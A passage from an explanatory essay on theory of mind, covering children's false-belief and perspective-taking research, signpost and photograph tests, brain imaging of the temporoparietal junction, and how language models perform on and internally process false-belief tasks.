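Their own study avoided both problems. All 76 three-year-olds saw the same deceptive objects, looked through the same peephole books and watched a doll search for things in a doll's house. Only the experimenter's sentences differed. One group heard "That's a tiger", another "I think that that's a tiger" and the third "He thinks that that's a tiger". The researchers also measured and accounted for memory, vocabulary and self-control.

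The children's average score rose from 1.97 to 2.29 out of five. Those who heard "I think" improved significantly more than those who heard simple sentences. Those who heard "He thinks" did not, but the difference between the "I think" and "He thinks" groups was not significant either. Children who already understood such sentences benefited less from hearing "I think". The estimated gain was 0.35 of a point per question for a child who had scored zero on a test of these sentences beforehand, and it shrank by about 0.03 for each point scored. The average score on that test was nearly 10, so a typical child's estimated gain was small. Children with better self-control gained more whichever sentences they heard. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues call this strong support for a causal role of grammar, which seems to overstate the evidence.

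German offers a separate reason to doubt that grammar holds children back. In German, "want" takes the same kind of clause as "think", literally "Mother wants that John goes to bed". Perner, Sprung and colleagues (2003), in *Want That Is Understood Well Before Say That, Think That, and False Belief*, found that children understood these sentences with "want" long before those with "say" or "think". When the mother said that John was going to bed while he was in fact still playing, about 70% answered that she had said or thought he was still playing. They began to answer correctly when they mastered the false-belief task. They already had the grammar, so their difficulty was in handling a view that conflicts with the facts.

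### Tests of theory of mind that do not agree

Other researchers question whether theory of mind is a single ability. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019), Warnell and Redcay gave preschoolers, school-aged children and adults tests that varied in format, difficulty, emotional content and whether they required explicit answers. Warnell's laboratory at Texas State University summarised the result in *Lab Paper Accepted!*, saying that the measures "are not related" at any of the three ages.

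Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues report in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies* that Warnell and Redcay found no significant association in four- and six-year-olds between a combined false-belief score and understanding that people can hide their emotions. The score was also unrelated to the "eyes" test, which involves judging a person's state of mind from a photograph of their eyes, and to a test of noticing tactless remarks.

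The weak agreement among these tests counts against using a single score for theory of mind, but it counts less against Perner's claim. Reading an expression from a pair of eyes does not require relating two views of one thing, so his theory gives no reason to expect it to correlate with false belief. If anything, the weak agreement makes the correlation with the naming game more interesting. One more correlation would mean little if all the tests preschoolers take were correlated. Instead, false belief appears closely related to the naming game and unrelated to some tests that sound more similar.

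The tactlessness test is more of a problem, because a tactless remark usually involves a speaker who does not know something that the listener does, so children who understand false belief should do better on it. Psychologists class it as an advanced test, though, and if nearly all young children fail, their scores vary too little to show a correlation. Scores on different false-belief tasks do correlate with each other. Priewasser and colleagues found a correlation between the standard story and the Duplo doll version in their 73 children, even though the two tasks look quite different.

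### Learning two things together and needing one for the other

If the correlations are sound and self-control does not explain them away, children acquire false-belief attribution and at least one form of perspective coordination together. It does not follow that false-belief attribution presupposes perspective coordination, because a correlation is the same in both directions and so cannot show which ability depends on the other.

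If 100 children do the naming game and the false-belief task, 50 might pass both, 30 might fail both, and 20 might pass only one. The correlation between the tasks would be 0.65 whether those 20 all passed only the naming game or all passed only the false-belief task. We would expect the first pattern if attributing a false belief required coordination and something more. The second would mean that the 20 children attribute false beliefs without being able to coordinate. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look at which task the children failed, using tests accurate enough to rule out luck.

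The evidence about visual perspectives is mixed. The autistic children in Reed and Peterson's study passed the perspective tasks and failed the false-belief tasks, which is consistent with Perner's argument. The four-year-olds in Hamilton's study had a fair theory-of-mind score but were still guessing about Susan's view. This is not obviously consistent with the argument, unless they earned their points on the easier theory-of-mind questions or the pictures were too hard.

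Training studies could settle more than they have so far. Lohmann and Tomasello taught children to talk about an object in two ways and then tested them on belief. In the reverse experiment, researchers would teach children about mistaken characters until they reliably passed the false-belief task and its true-belief control, then play the naming game with them. If attributing a false belief requires linking files, these children should be able to offer "bunny" for "rabbit" without practice. If a child still could not, but could explain that Max is wrong about where the chocolate is, the same chocolate she knows is in the green cupboard, she would have acquired one ability without the other.

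## Whether adults and the brain process belief and perspective separately

Children usually learn to read and write together, but a stroke can take away either ability and leave the other. Some patients, for example, can write a letter but cannot read it back. Similarly, children could acquire false-belief attribution and perspective coordination together and still use different processes for them as adults.

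A result like this, in which one ability is impaired and the other is not, is called a dissociation. If doctors had only met patients who could read but not write, the explanation might be that writing is harder, and so suffers first when some ability that both depend on weakens. Patients who can write but not read make that explanation unlikely, because writing would have to be both harder and easier than reading. Psychologists call such a pair of findings a double dissociation. A double dissociation does not show that the abilities share nothing, since reading and writing both require knowledge of letters.

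A difference in response time is much weaker evidence. People take longer to read a long word than a short one, but that doesn't show that they have a separate system for each. If adults answer questions about belief more slowly than questions about perspective, they may be using a different process, or they may be using the same process for longer or with an added step.

### The hare under the bucket

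Experimenters usually test belief with stories and visual perspective with pictures of objects, so any difference between the results may come from the materials. In *Dissociating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning using a novel integrated paradigm*, Green, Shaw and Kessler asked adults both kinds of question about the same scene. They preregistered their three online experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

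In the first two experiments, the participant looks over a woman's shoulder at a table with a hare or a toy locomotive on it, facing one of four ways. A bucket then covers the object and the woman leaves. Half the time, the other object replaces it while she is away. She comes back and sits either in her old chair or at the side of the table, a quarter turn from the participant's viewpoint. The participant then reads either "What will she actually see?", which is about her visual perspective, or "What will she expect to see?", which is about her belief. The participant presses the space bar after picturing the answer, which gives the response time, and then chooses it from eight images.

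If the object has not changed, both questions have the same answer. A participant who sees the front of the hare should say that the woman at the side will see its side and that she expects to see its side. The main comparison used only trials in which the object stayed the same. In the third experiment, the object always changed and the woman either watched the change or missed it, and the main comparison used the trials in which she watched.

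These are the average response times, in seconds, when the woman sat at the side:

| Experiment | See, true belief | Expect, true belief | See, false belief | Expect, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (42 people) | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.91 |
| 2 (62 people) | 1.59 | 1.70 | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| 3 (51 people) | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.22 |

When the woman's belief was true, people took about a tenth of a second longer to say what she expected than what she would see. When she sat in her old chair and shared the participant's view, this difference disappeared in the first two experiments but not in the third. Errors were rare and showed no consistent pattern.

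The belief question might be slower because people have to recall the first object. To test this, Green and colleagues' second experiment also asked participants what they themselves had seen at first and what they would see now. Participants answered faster about the first object, so recall is unlikely to explain the delay. Green and colleagues suggest instead that people can judge the woman's view from a simple record of how the object faces her, as in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind, but have to reason about her mind to judge her belief. For example, she may have heard about a swap while she was out or forgotten what was on the table. They offer this as a conjecture, and people may also hesitate because "expect" is less definite than "actually see".

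The result is weaker evidence about false belief than the paper's title suggests. Participants can't say what the woman expects to see from her new chair without working out how the object looks from there. The belief question therefore includes the perspective question, and we would expect slower answers to it if people take her perspective and then do something more. With this question, the experiments could not have shown that people judge beliefs without taking perspectives.

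A true belief also does not conflict with what the participant knows is under the bucket, so the main comparison leaves out the conflict that, according to Perner, makes coordination necessary. The false-belief trials include it, and in all three experiments people responded more slowly about false beliefs than about true ones. But the table shows that they were also slower to say what the woman would *see* when she had a false belief. In the first experiment, responses were 0.42 seconds slower for seeing and 0.43 seconds slower for expecting. The change of object may explain the slower responses in the first two experiments, since it gave participants two objects to keep in mind. In the third experiment the object changed every time, yet people still judged the woman's view more slowly if she had missed the change.

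Her mistake apparently interfered even when the question was only about what she would see. That does not look like two independent systems, but participants learned which question they had to answer only at the end, so they may have prepared for both. Green and colleagues also excluded 38 people from the second experiment for getting too few answers right, so the figures come from people who coped well with a confusing task.

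### Old photographs and wrong signposts

Researchers can also look for separate processes by removing beliefs from the false-belief task and seeing who still fails. Zaitchik published such a test in 1990, and researchers have since adapted it for language models. Someone photographs an object with a Polaroid camera, and the object moves to a new place while the picture develops. The child has to say where the object is in the picture. As in the story of Max, the right answer is the old location, but here nobody has a false belief.

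Autistic children tend to pass the photograph test while failing the false-belief task. A Macmillan textbook figure based on data that Leslie and Thaiss published in 1992 shows the opposite pattern in typically developing four-year-olds, who did better on the false-belief task than on the photograph test. Together these results look like a double dissociation, and many psychologists concluded that people have a special mechanism for thinking about minds and that autism impairs it. However, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign show the same pattern as autistic children, passing the photograph test but struggling with false belief. Early access to language may therefore matter more for understanding beliefs than for understanding pictures.

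Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, argue that the two tests are not equivalent. Suppose Julia photographs an ice cream van by the pond, and the van then drives to the market place. Her picture is outdated, but it correctly shows where the van was when she took it. But if Julia believes the van is still by the pond, she is wrong about where it is now, so her view conflicts with ours. A photograph can mislead, as when someone puts a ten-year-old picture on a dating profile, but what is false then is the implied claim that the picture is recent.

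A signpost is different because it is meant to show where things are now. In an example from Leekam (2016), *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, a sign points to an ice cream van at the playground, and the van then moves to the church. Children have to say where the sign shows the van to be. The sign is now wrong about the van, just as a person could be. This is a useful test of Perner's theory because the child has to deal with a representation that conflicts with her own view but isn't in anyone's mind. If false belief is difficult because children have to relate a conflicting representation to their own view, false signs should be difficult for the same children.

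In typically developing children, scores on the sign and belief tests correlate strongly, even after researchers control for age and for scores on the photograph test. Leekam reports that children who practise either the sign or the belief test may improve on the other, but that practice does not transfer between the photograph and belief tests. In an experiment by Bowler and colleagues, autistic ten-year-olds did as badly with a misleading signal as with a false belief.

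Questions such as "Where does the sign show that the van is?" use difficult language, which might explain why the autistic children struggled. Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Non-Specificity and Theory of Mind*, therefore devised a version with an electric signpost and almost no language. The child first learns that the signpost turns towards whichever box contains an object. In the test, a screen hides the signpost and the child hears it turn. A woman then unplugs it, swaps the two boxes and briefly removes the screen. The signpost now points to the wrong box, so the child has to choose the other one. In the matching belief test, a woman who missed the swap marks the wrong box. In the photograph test, the clue is a picture taken before the swap.

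Iao and Leekam gave these tests to 18 autistic children and 18 typically developing children with similar vocabularies. The typically developing children did better than chance on beliefs, signs and photographs, while the autistic children did so only on photographs. The autistic children were also reliably worse than the comparison group on beliefs and signs, but not on photographs.

Perner would predict this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. The groups differed reliably on two tests and not on the third, which doesn't establish that the gap between them depended on the test. The researchers checked whether it did and found no reliable effect (p = 0.10), which is unsurprising with so few children and only three crucial trials per test. They also mention a study in which autistic children failed a modified photograph test, possibly because it required more self-control.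 The correlations are more persuasive. In both groups, children who did well on the belief test tended to do well on the sign test, even after the researchers accounted for their photograph scores.

Some researchers reject the broader claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind (*Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*). The comparison between signs and beliefs also holds for typically developing children, so it does not depend on that claim.

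In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave 11 patients matched tests of false beliefs and photographs. The patients performed very similarly on both. This counts against a special mechanism for beliefs. It also gives little support to Perner's account, because if photographs involve no conflict of perspectives, we might expect some patients to fail the belief tests but pass the photograph tests.

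### Regions that respond to beliefs and viewpoints

Functional brain imaging shows which regions become more active during a task, usually by tracking changes in blood flow. Researchers compare activity during the task with activity during a control task that is as similar as possible, so the result depends heavily on the control. For false beliefs, the usual control is a story about an outdated photograph. A participant might read that Emily believes John's Ford is a Porsche because he told her so, and then read about a photograph that shows an apple on a branch, though the apple has since fallen.

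Researchers have been most interested in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), the region behind and above the ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The right TPJ responds more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about photographs, and more strongly to descriptions of a person's thoughts than to descriptions of their appearance or bodily sensations. The left TPJ seems to be less selective for mental states. Perner and colleagues had participants read about children who turn a signpost so that it points to the golf course instead of the monastery. These stories activated the left TPJ as strongly as stories about false beliefs, and more strongly than stories about photographs. In the right TPJ, the signpost stories did not produce as strong a response as the false-belief stories.

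This suggests that the left TPJ handles conflicting perspectives of any kind and the right TPJ handles beliefs. If so, tasks about visual perspective should activate the left side but not the right. Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues (2013), in *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, tested this by pooling 25 imaging studies of false belief and 14 of visual perspective-taking. Their main results were as follows:

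| Region | False belief | Visual perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Left TPJ, upper part | Yes | Yes |
| Precuneus (inner surface of the parietal lobe) | Yes | Yes |
| Left middle occipital gyrus (near an area that responds to bodies) | Yes | Yes |
| Right TPJ | Yes | No |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Yes | No |
| Left lateral prefrontal cortex | No | Yes |

Perner's account predicts the overlap in the left TPJ, but the overlap is small. Its main part, in the angular gyrus, covers 19 voxels (the small cubes into which software divides a scan), compared with 917 for the false-belief cluster on that side. The visual studies also used different tasks. Three tested Level 1, five tested Level 2, and six asked participants to imagine moving to a new viewpoint, often with nobody else there. Three of the five Level 2 studies had found activity near the shared spot in the angular gyrus, but none of the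 five had found any near the shared spot in the precuneus. The overlap in the precuneus is therefore weak evidence about Level 2.

An earlier experiment found no overlap between visual perspective-taking and judging which of two objects a character preferred. Schurz and colleagues reply that preferences involve no difference in perspective, since people with different tastes need not disagree about anything. This reply fits Perner's account of desire, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever a theory-of-mind task shows no overlap, the theory's defenders can say that the task does not involve conflicting perspectives.

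Arora, Schurz and Perner (2017), in *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT*, extended the comparison to six kinds of theory-of-mind task, including judging character traits, reading expressions from eyes and playing strategic games. All six activate a common core in the medial prefrontal cortex and both TPJs. The visual perspective-taking tasks did not overlap with this core, although the researchers had expected some overlap on the left. In the angular gyrus, the visual tasks overlapped only with false-belief tasks. Since seeing is a mental state, Arora and colleagues conclude that the core does not deal with mental states in general. They suggest calling it a network for "belief-desire psychology", which predicts and explains what people do. They think that only the false-belief and visual tasks share a concern with people's differing views.

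When pooled studies scanned different people, two brain regions can appear adjacent or overlapping only because the people differed. Ogawa and Matsuyama (2023), in *Heterogeneity of social cognition between visual perspective-taking and theory of mind*, avoided this by giving a belief task and a visual perspective-taking task to the same 31 adults. In the visual task, participants either worked out how an object looked to a character standing beside it or, as a control, imagined the object turning. The belief and visual tasks shared 69 voxels at the back of the TPJ, while the belief task alone activated 3,124 across the brain. Within the TPJ, activity for beliefs peaked further forward and higher up. But two findings conflict with the idea that the right TPJ handles only beliefs. The visual task activated the TPJ on both sides, and *Perspective taking in the human brain* cites a finding from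 mild electrical stimulation that both TPJs contribute to visual perspective-taking.

Even a voxel that both tasks activate contains many neurons, and each task may use different ones. Subtracting a control task may also hide activity that the two tasks share. Adults are slower to say how many objects they can see when an onscreen character sees a different number, which suggests that they sometimes take the character's view without being asked. If they also do this during the control task, the subtraction removes some of the activity that researchers are looking for. Schurz et al. (2015) still thought that imaging had not yet shown a strong link between visual perspective-taking and theory of mind.

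A 2025 imaging study weakens the link, particularly for Level 2. It compared Level 1 and Level 2 in the same people by measuring how brain activity differed between trials where the participant's view matched the other person's and trials where it did not. A second experiment used ambiguous and unambiguous objects to separate Level 2 from the effects of a confusing picture. In both experiments, Level 2 produced especially high activity in the dorsal attention network, which helps people direct their attention in space. The results fit the view that people can manage Level 2 by shifting attention and holding back their own answer.

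### One shared process or two systems

The evidence is consistent with at least two explanations. False-belief attribution and Level 2 perspective-taking may share a process that relates different views of the same thing. False-belief attribution would also require reasoning about what people think and want, and Level 2 perspective-taking would also require mentally rotating a scene. Alternatively, the two may be separate systems that often work together, because people who see a thing differently often believe different things about it.

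The slower answers about belief and the brain scans fit either a shared process or separate ones. The small patch of overlap in the left TPJ could be the shared process, or it could contain two separate groups of neurons. The findings with signs favour a shared process, because separate systems for minds and visual viewpoints would not explain why results for false signs track those for false beliefs. A defender of separate systems could reply that one handles all misrepresentation, mental or not, and the other handles viewpoints.

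That answer is plausible, but it does not separate belief from perspective *coordination*. Adults in scanners never have to say how the two views fit together, and neither do participants in the turtle task. The adults may not even have to think about a person. Green and colleagues cite experiments in which people mentally turned themselves towards an empty chair in the same way as towards someone sitting in it. The test whose results most resemble those for false belief is the false-sign test, which has no second viewpoint to imagine but does involve two conflicting representations of where one thing is.

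Brain injuries could provide much stronger evidence for separate processes if one patient could recognise that a signpost was wrong but not that Max was, and another had the opposite problem. For now, it seems likely that adults can work out how a table looks from the other side using a process that attributing beliefs does not require. But there is little sign that they use separate processes to compare a person's false belief and a wrong signpost with the facts.

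## How language models answer false-belief questions

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks and found that the best model did about as well as six-year-old children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand so that no model could have memorised them. Twenty of the tasks resemble the story of Max. The other twenty, which *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes, involve containers with misleading labels. For example, a bag is labelled "chocolate" but is full of popcorn, and the model has to say what Sam, who has only read the label, believes is inside.

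Each of Kosinski's tasks had a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and reversed versions of all four, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. A model guessing between two answers would solve fewer than one task in 250. Two models, from November 2022 and March 2023, solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75% in June 2023. Kosinski suggested that something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. He thought that if it had not, the tests might not measure theory of mind in people either.

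### Ullman's alterations

In February 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman had already challenged an early version of this work in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and changed a detail in each so that the character would no longer be mistaken. One was the story of Sam's bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 mostly kept answering as if nothing had changed.

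Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with the same changes, in case newer models had learned Ullman's. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer about the character's belief, and the four reasoning models' average score on the new stories.

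| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: wrong answer | Reasoning models: score |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 81% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 88% |
| The basket and box are transparent | 94% | 13% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
| Mark tells John about the move | 97% | 100% |
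| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | Not reported |

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine correctly answers 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to spacing. When the bag was transparent, it correctly predicted that Sam would be delighted because she loves popcorn, but an extra space between two sentences changed "popcorn" to "chocolate" in its answer.

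These failures are evidence against belief tracking as well as against an understanding of belief. Even an observer who only recorded where each person last saw the cat would know that Mark, who put it in the box, expects it to be there.

De Haan and colleagues think the reasoning models failed on the transparent containers and the "on" stories because these require picturing the scene. That may be part of the reason, but the same models did well with a see-through shoe box, where the story adds that you can see what is inside. They could apparently use this fact when it was stated. The "on" story was also less clear than Ullman's, in which John looks around the room. In the new version, Adu comes back not knowing what happened while he was away, and a reader might reasonably expect him to go to where he left his flower.

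Ullman's eight stories altered only two of the 40 tasks, as *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, but some later models also got true-belief questions wrong. De Haan and colleagues reprint results for a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, on which OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o answered 39% of the false-belief questions correctly and 81% of the true-belief ones. A model that expected characters to be wrong would get results like o1-preview's, and one that reported where things really are would get results like GPT-4o's.

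The gap between how well models handle true and false beliefs seems to be closing. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports on six models and a group of people, who each did 600 tasks that involved getting others to believe something. The models did worse when the belief was false, but this difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The newest models outperformed people on these tasks.

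### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about these results partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same computations. For example, a table of products can give the same answers as a person doing long multiplication, but looking up an answer in the table involves no multiplication.

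An analogy with the mirror test offers a way out of Kosinski's dilemma. Psychologists test whether a child or an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children. Similarly, the false-belief task may reveal an understanding of belief in children even if models pass it in some other way.

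Hu and colleagues warn that wrong answers can also mislead. A model that fails the transparent-bag story may have trouble with transparency rather than belief. People also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* found that GPT-4 models performed at or above the level of 1,907 human participants on the original kind of false-belief task.

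We can learn about a model's computations by asking it the same question in two settings and comparing its answers. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) described a man choosing between a box of fruit beside him and a basket 50 steps away. They varied what he liked, what he believed was in each container and what was really there. They then replaced the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Every fruit problem had an exact counterpart among the films, so a model with a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should make matching predictions. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at 0.48. When it had to infer the man's beliefs from his choice, the correlation was 0.78, so it was more consistent at inferring beliefs than at predicting actions.

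### How to find the parts that matter

Researchers can also look inside a model if its developer has published it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of layers. Most layers contain dozens of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the time the model has processed the last token of a question, that token's list must contain enough information to produce the answer.

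A head's activations are the numbers it produces while the model processes a text. To find out what a head contributes, researchers run the model on one prompt, save the head's activations, and use them to replace the head's activations on a second prompt. If the answer changes as they predicted, the head carries information about the difference between the prompts.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used this method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 heads, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob, the owner, then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model is asked where Alice would go to find the truck. It should say Elm Avenue if she missed the move and Juniper Lane if she saw it.

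These two versions differ both in the answer and in whether Alice's belief is out of date. To separate the two, the researchers exchanged the streets in one version:

- In the first story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. The answer is Elm Avenue.
- In the second story, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice watches. The answer is again Elm Avenue.

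Suppose a head carries only the information that Alice's belief is out of date. If the researchers copy its activations from the first story into the second, the model should answer as if her belief were out of date there too. Its answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck was at first, even though the correct answer in both stories is Elm Avenue. Copying the activations of a head that carried the answer itself would not cause this shift, because the answer is the same in both stories.

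The researchers measured each head's effect using logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They subtracted the correct answer's logit from the predicted answer's and recorded how much this difference grew after the swap. They also made pairs in which only the answer changed and pairs in which both things changed.

### Divergence heads and retrieval heads

The attention heads that mattered for determining whether Alice's belief was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered for the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers detect when a stored representation differs from the world, and that later heads retrieve the answer.

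If these steps are separate, their effects might simply add. The researchers tested this by adding each head's effect in the first kind of pair to its effect in the second. Across all 1,920 heads, the sums correlated at 0.98 with the effects in pairs where both things changed, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. The agreement depended on individual heads, not just their layers. With negative effects counted as zero, the correlation was 0.97, but it never exceeded 0.45 when the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer. In a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, the correlation was 0.99. These correlations don't measure how often a model answers correctly.

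The researchers then tested versions of the task without beliefs. One is a photograph test, with a picture of the truck taken before or after it moves. Another uses lists in the programming language Python. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a second list, which keeps its old values when `a` changes, just as a photograph taken before the move still shows the truck in its old place. The instruction `b = a` only gives the first list a second name, so a change to `a` also appears under `b`.

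Mostly the same heads mattered in all three versions. The divergence effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for Python. In people, by contrast, the right TPJ responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the heads carried the same signal. They selected 22 divergence heads and calculated the average difference in their outputs between outdated and up-to-date photographs. Adding this difference to the heads' outputs during belief stories shifted the scores towards the other answer by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for the difference calculated from belief stories and 15.6 for the one from Python. When they shuffled the differences among the heads, the effect was less than 1 logit. The transfer was weaker in other directions. For example, the difference from belief stories had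 only 36% as much effect on Python questions as the one from Python.

It is less clear how much this signal determines the model's final answer when a belief is false. In another experiment, the researchers edited the last token's list of numbers after layer 41 to make false-belief stories look more like true-belief ones. The retrieval heads then drew more on the truck's current location than on its old one. But accuracy on false beliefs fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, and a random edit of the same size lowered it almost as much. The reverse edit had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on true beliefs from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random edit lowered it to 85.8%.

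The study covers two mid-sized models and three simple story templates, each with one change and two possible answers. The researchers did not test more complicated stories, though they cite a set, built to be difficult, on which GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time. They also did not test whether the signal distinguishes Alice's belief from Bob's, and their method may have missed belief-specific heads.

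### Keeping track of who knows what

A year earlier, *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) described how a model keeps each character's information separate. The study covered three models, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and mainly used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character cannot know.

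The researchers found that the models mark each character, object and drink by its order in the story and store the marks for Carla, the cup and coffee together. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the mark for the second drink, then uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each step a lookback, because the model returns to information it stored earlier. If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to add her actions to what it has recorded for him.

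The best evidence comes from swapping activations between two stories. In the original story, beer was the first drink and coffee the second, and the correct answer was coffee. In the other story, the correct answer was tea, the first drink. The researchers replaced the activations at the end of the original prompt with those from the other prompt. When they did this in the model's middle layers, it answered "beer", which was correct for neither story but was the first drink in the original. Those activations evidently encoded the drink's place in the order, not its name. The same swap in later layers produced "tea".

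A record of a character, an object and its state is very close to what Butterfill and Apperly call a registration. But nobody in these stories holds a false belief, because a character who missed the other's action doesn't know what the container holds. The experiment therefore shows how a model can keep records for different people, but not how it handles a record that conflicts with the facts. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects the old or the current value and a lookback fetches it.

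Other researchers have separately decoded what a character believes and what is true in the story from a model's activations, usually by training a simple program to recognise the patterns. Hu and colleagues cite similar work that found information about true and false beliefs in a model's internal representations. These findings show that a model can represent two accounts of a story at once, but not that it uses both to answer or relates them to each other.

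### Prompts that list what a character knows

SimToM (Wilf et al., 2023) has a model first list only what the character knows, then answer the question from that list. Decompose-ToM (2025) breaks a question about beliefs into smaller ones, and Thought Tracing (2025) keeps several hypotheses about a character's state of mind and weighs them as the story unfolds. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes list what a character knows without being asked to.

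Wilf and colleagues reported that SimToM improved models' answers, but when Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues (2025) tried it on five models in *UniToMBench*, all five did worse on false-belief questions. GPT-4o's score on these questions fell from 89.5% to 79.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 42.3% to 15.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o did improve on stories about things like lies and jokes, from 68.6% to 81.6%. Thiyagarajan and colleagues think that taking a character's viewpoint can lead models to invent details or focus on irrelevant ones.

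When the method helps, filtering would explain the gain just as well as perspective-taking, which is what people call it. Suppose a model reads the story of Max and lists what he knows. It leaves out that his mother moved the chocolate, because he was outside at the time. The list then records that Max put his chocolate in the blue cupboard and went out to play. From this list, the model can answer "blue" as if nobody had moved the chocolate. It has to work out what Max witnessed, which is similar to Level 1 perspective-taking, but it never has to compare his view with the facts.

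A model that answers from the filtered list resembles the three-year-olds who fetched "the green one" without considering that the object looked blue to them. The gains therefore show that some models answer better after setting aside what the character doesn't know, but not that answering requires relating two perspectives. A better test would be to ask the model whether Max is *right* about where the chocolate is, because it could not tell from the filtered list alone.

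### Is divergence detection coordination?

By Perner's definition, coordinating perspectives requires representing two differing views as views of the same thing. A model answering the question about Alice has access to both of the truck's locations and a signal that helps select one. This is enough for belief tracking, but someone with two unlinked mental files could do the same without coordinating perspectives.

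A model may be able to detect that Elm Avenue and Juniper Lane conflict without representing them as locations of the same truck. They conflict only as locations of the same truck at the same time, so one could argue that a model that detects the conflict must have matched them. But a thermostat also compares a room's temperature with its setting, and it does not represent the two as being about the same room.

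It is also uncertain whether the heads detect a conflict. In the false-belief versions of the truck story, Alice misses the move, so the heads may respond to her missing it rather than to her false belief. Researchers could test this by having Bob move the truck and return it while she is away, so that she misses both moves but is still right about where it is. Some evidence from Python suggests that the signal is less specific than a conflict over the answer. The divergence heads distinguished a copied list from a second name for the original even when the question was about an unchanged element.

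The results with photographs and Python are a stronger reason to doubt that the heads coordinate perspectives. According to Perner, an outdated photograph does not conflict with the facts. A copied list is a separate list, not a view of the original. If the same heads do the same job in these tasks, that job cannot be recognising that two views of one thing conflict. Divergence detection is therefore not perspective coordination on Perner's definition, though a model that coordinates perspectives might well use it.

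Misleading signposts, which do conflict with the facts, would be a useful next test. Heads that responded to false beliefs and wrong signposts, but not to old photographs or copied lists, would be much better candidates for coordination. Sahin and colleagues only asked models where Alice would go, but researchers could also ask them to explain her mistake. To explain that she is wrong about the same truck that Bob parked on Juniper Lane, a model would have to use both locations together.

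## How models do on perspective and coordination tests

A model that records where Alice last saw the taco truck can predict where she will go without working out how anything looks to her. Language models have done much worse on tests of visual perspective-taking, which require working out how things look to someone else.

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, gave 22 models 8,513 multiple-choice questions from 46 tasks, most of which they adapted from psychology. The models came out between July 2023 (e.g. Llama 2) and late 2025 (e.g. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max). Each question counts towards one narrow ability, such as understanding false beliefs about location, and the researchers group these abilities into categories. The best models got more than 80% of all questions right. In the "percept" category, however, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, as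 every question had four options.

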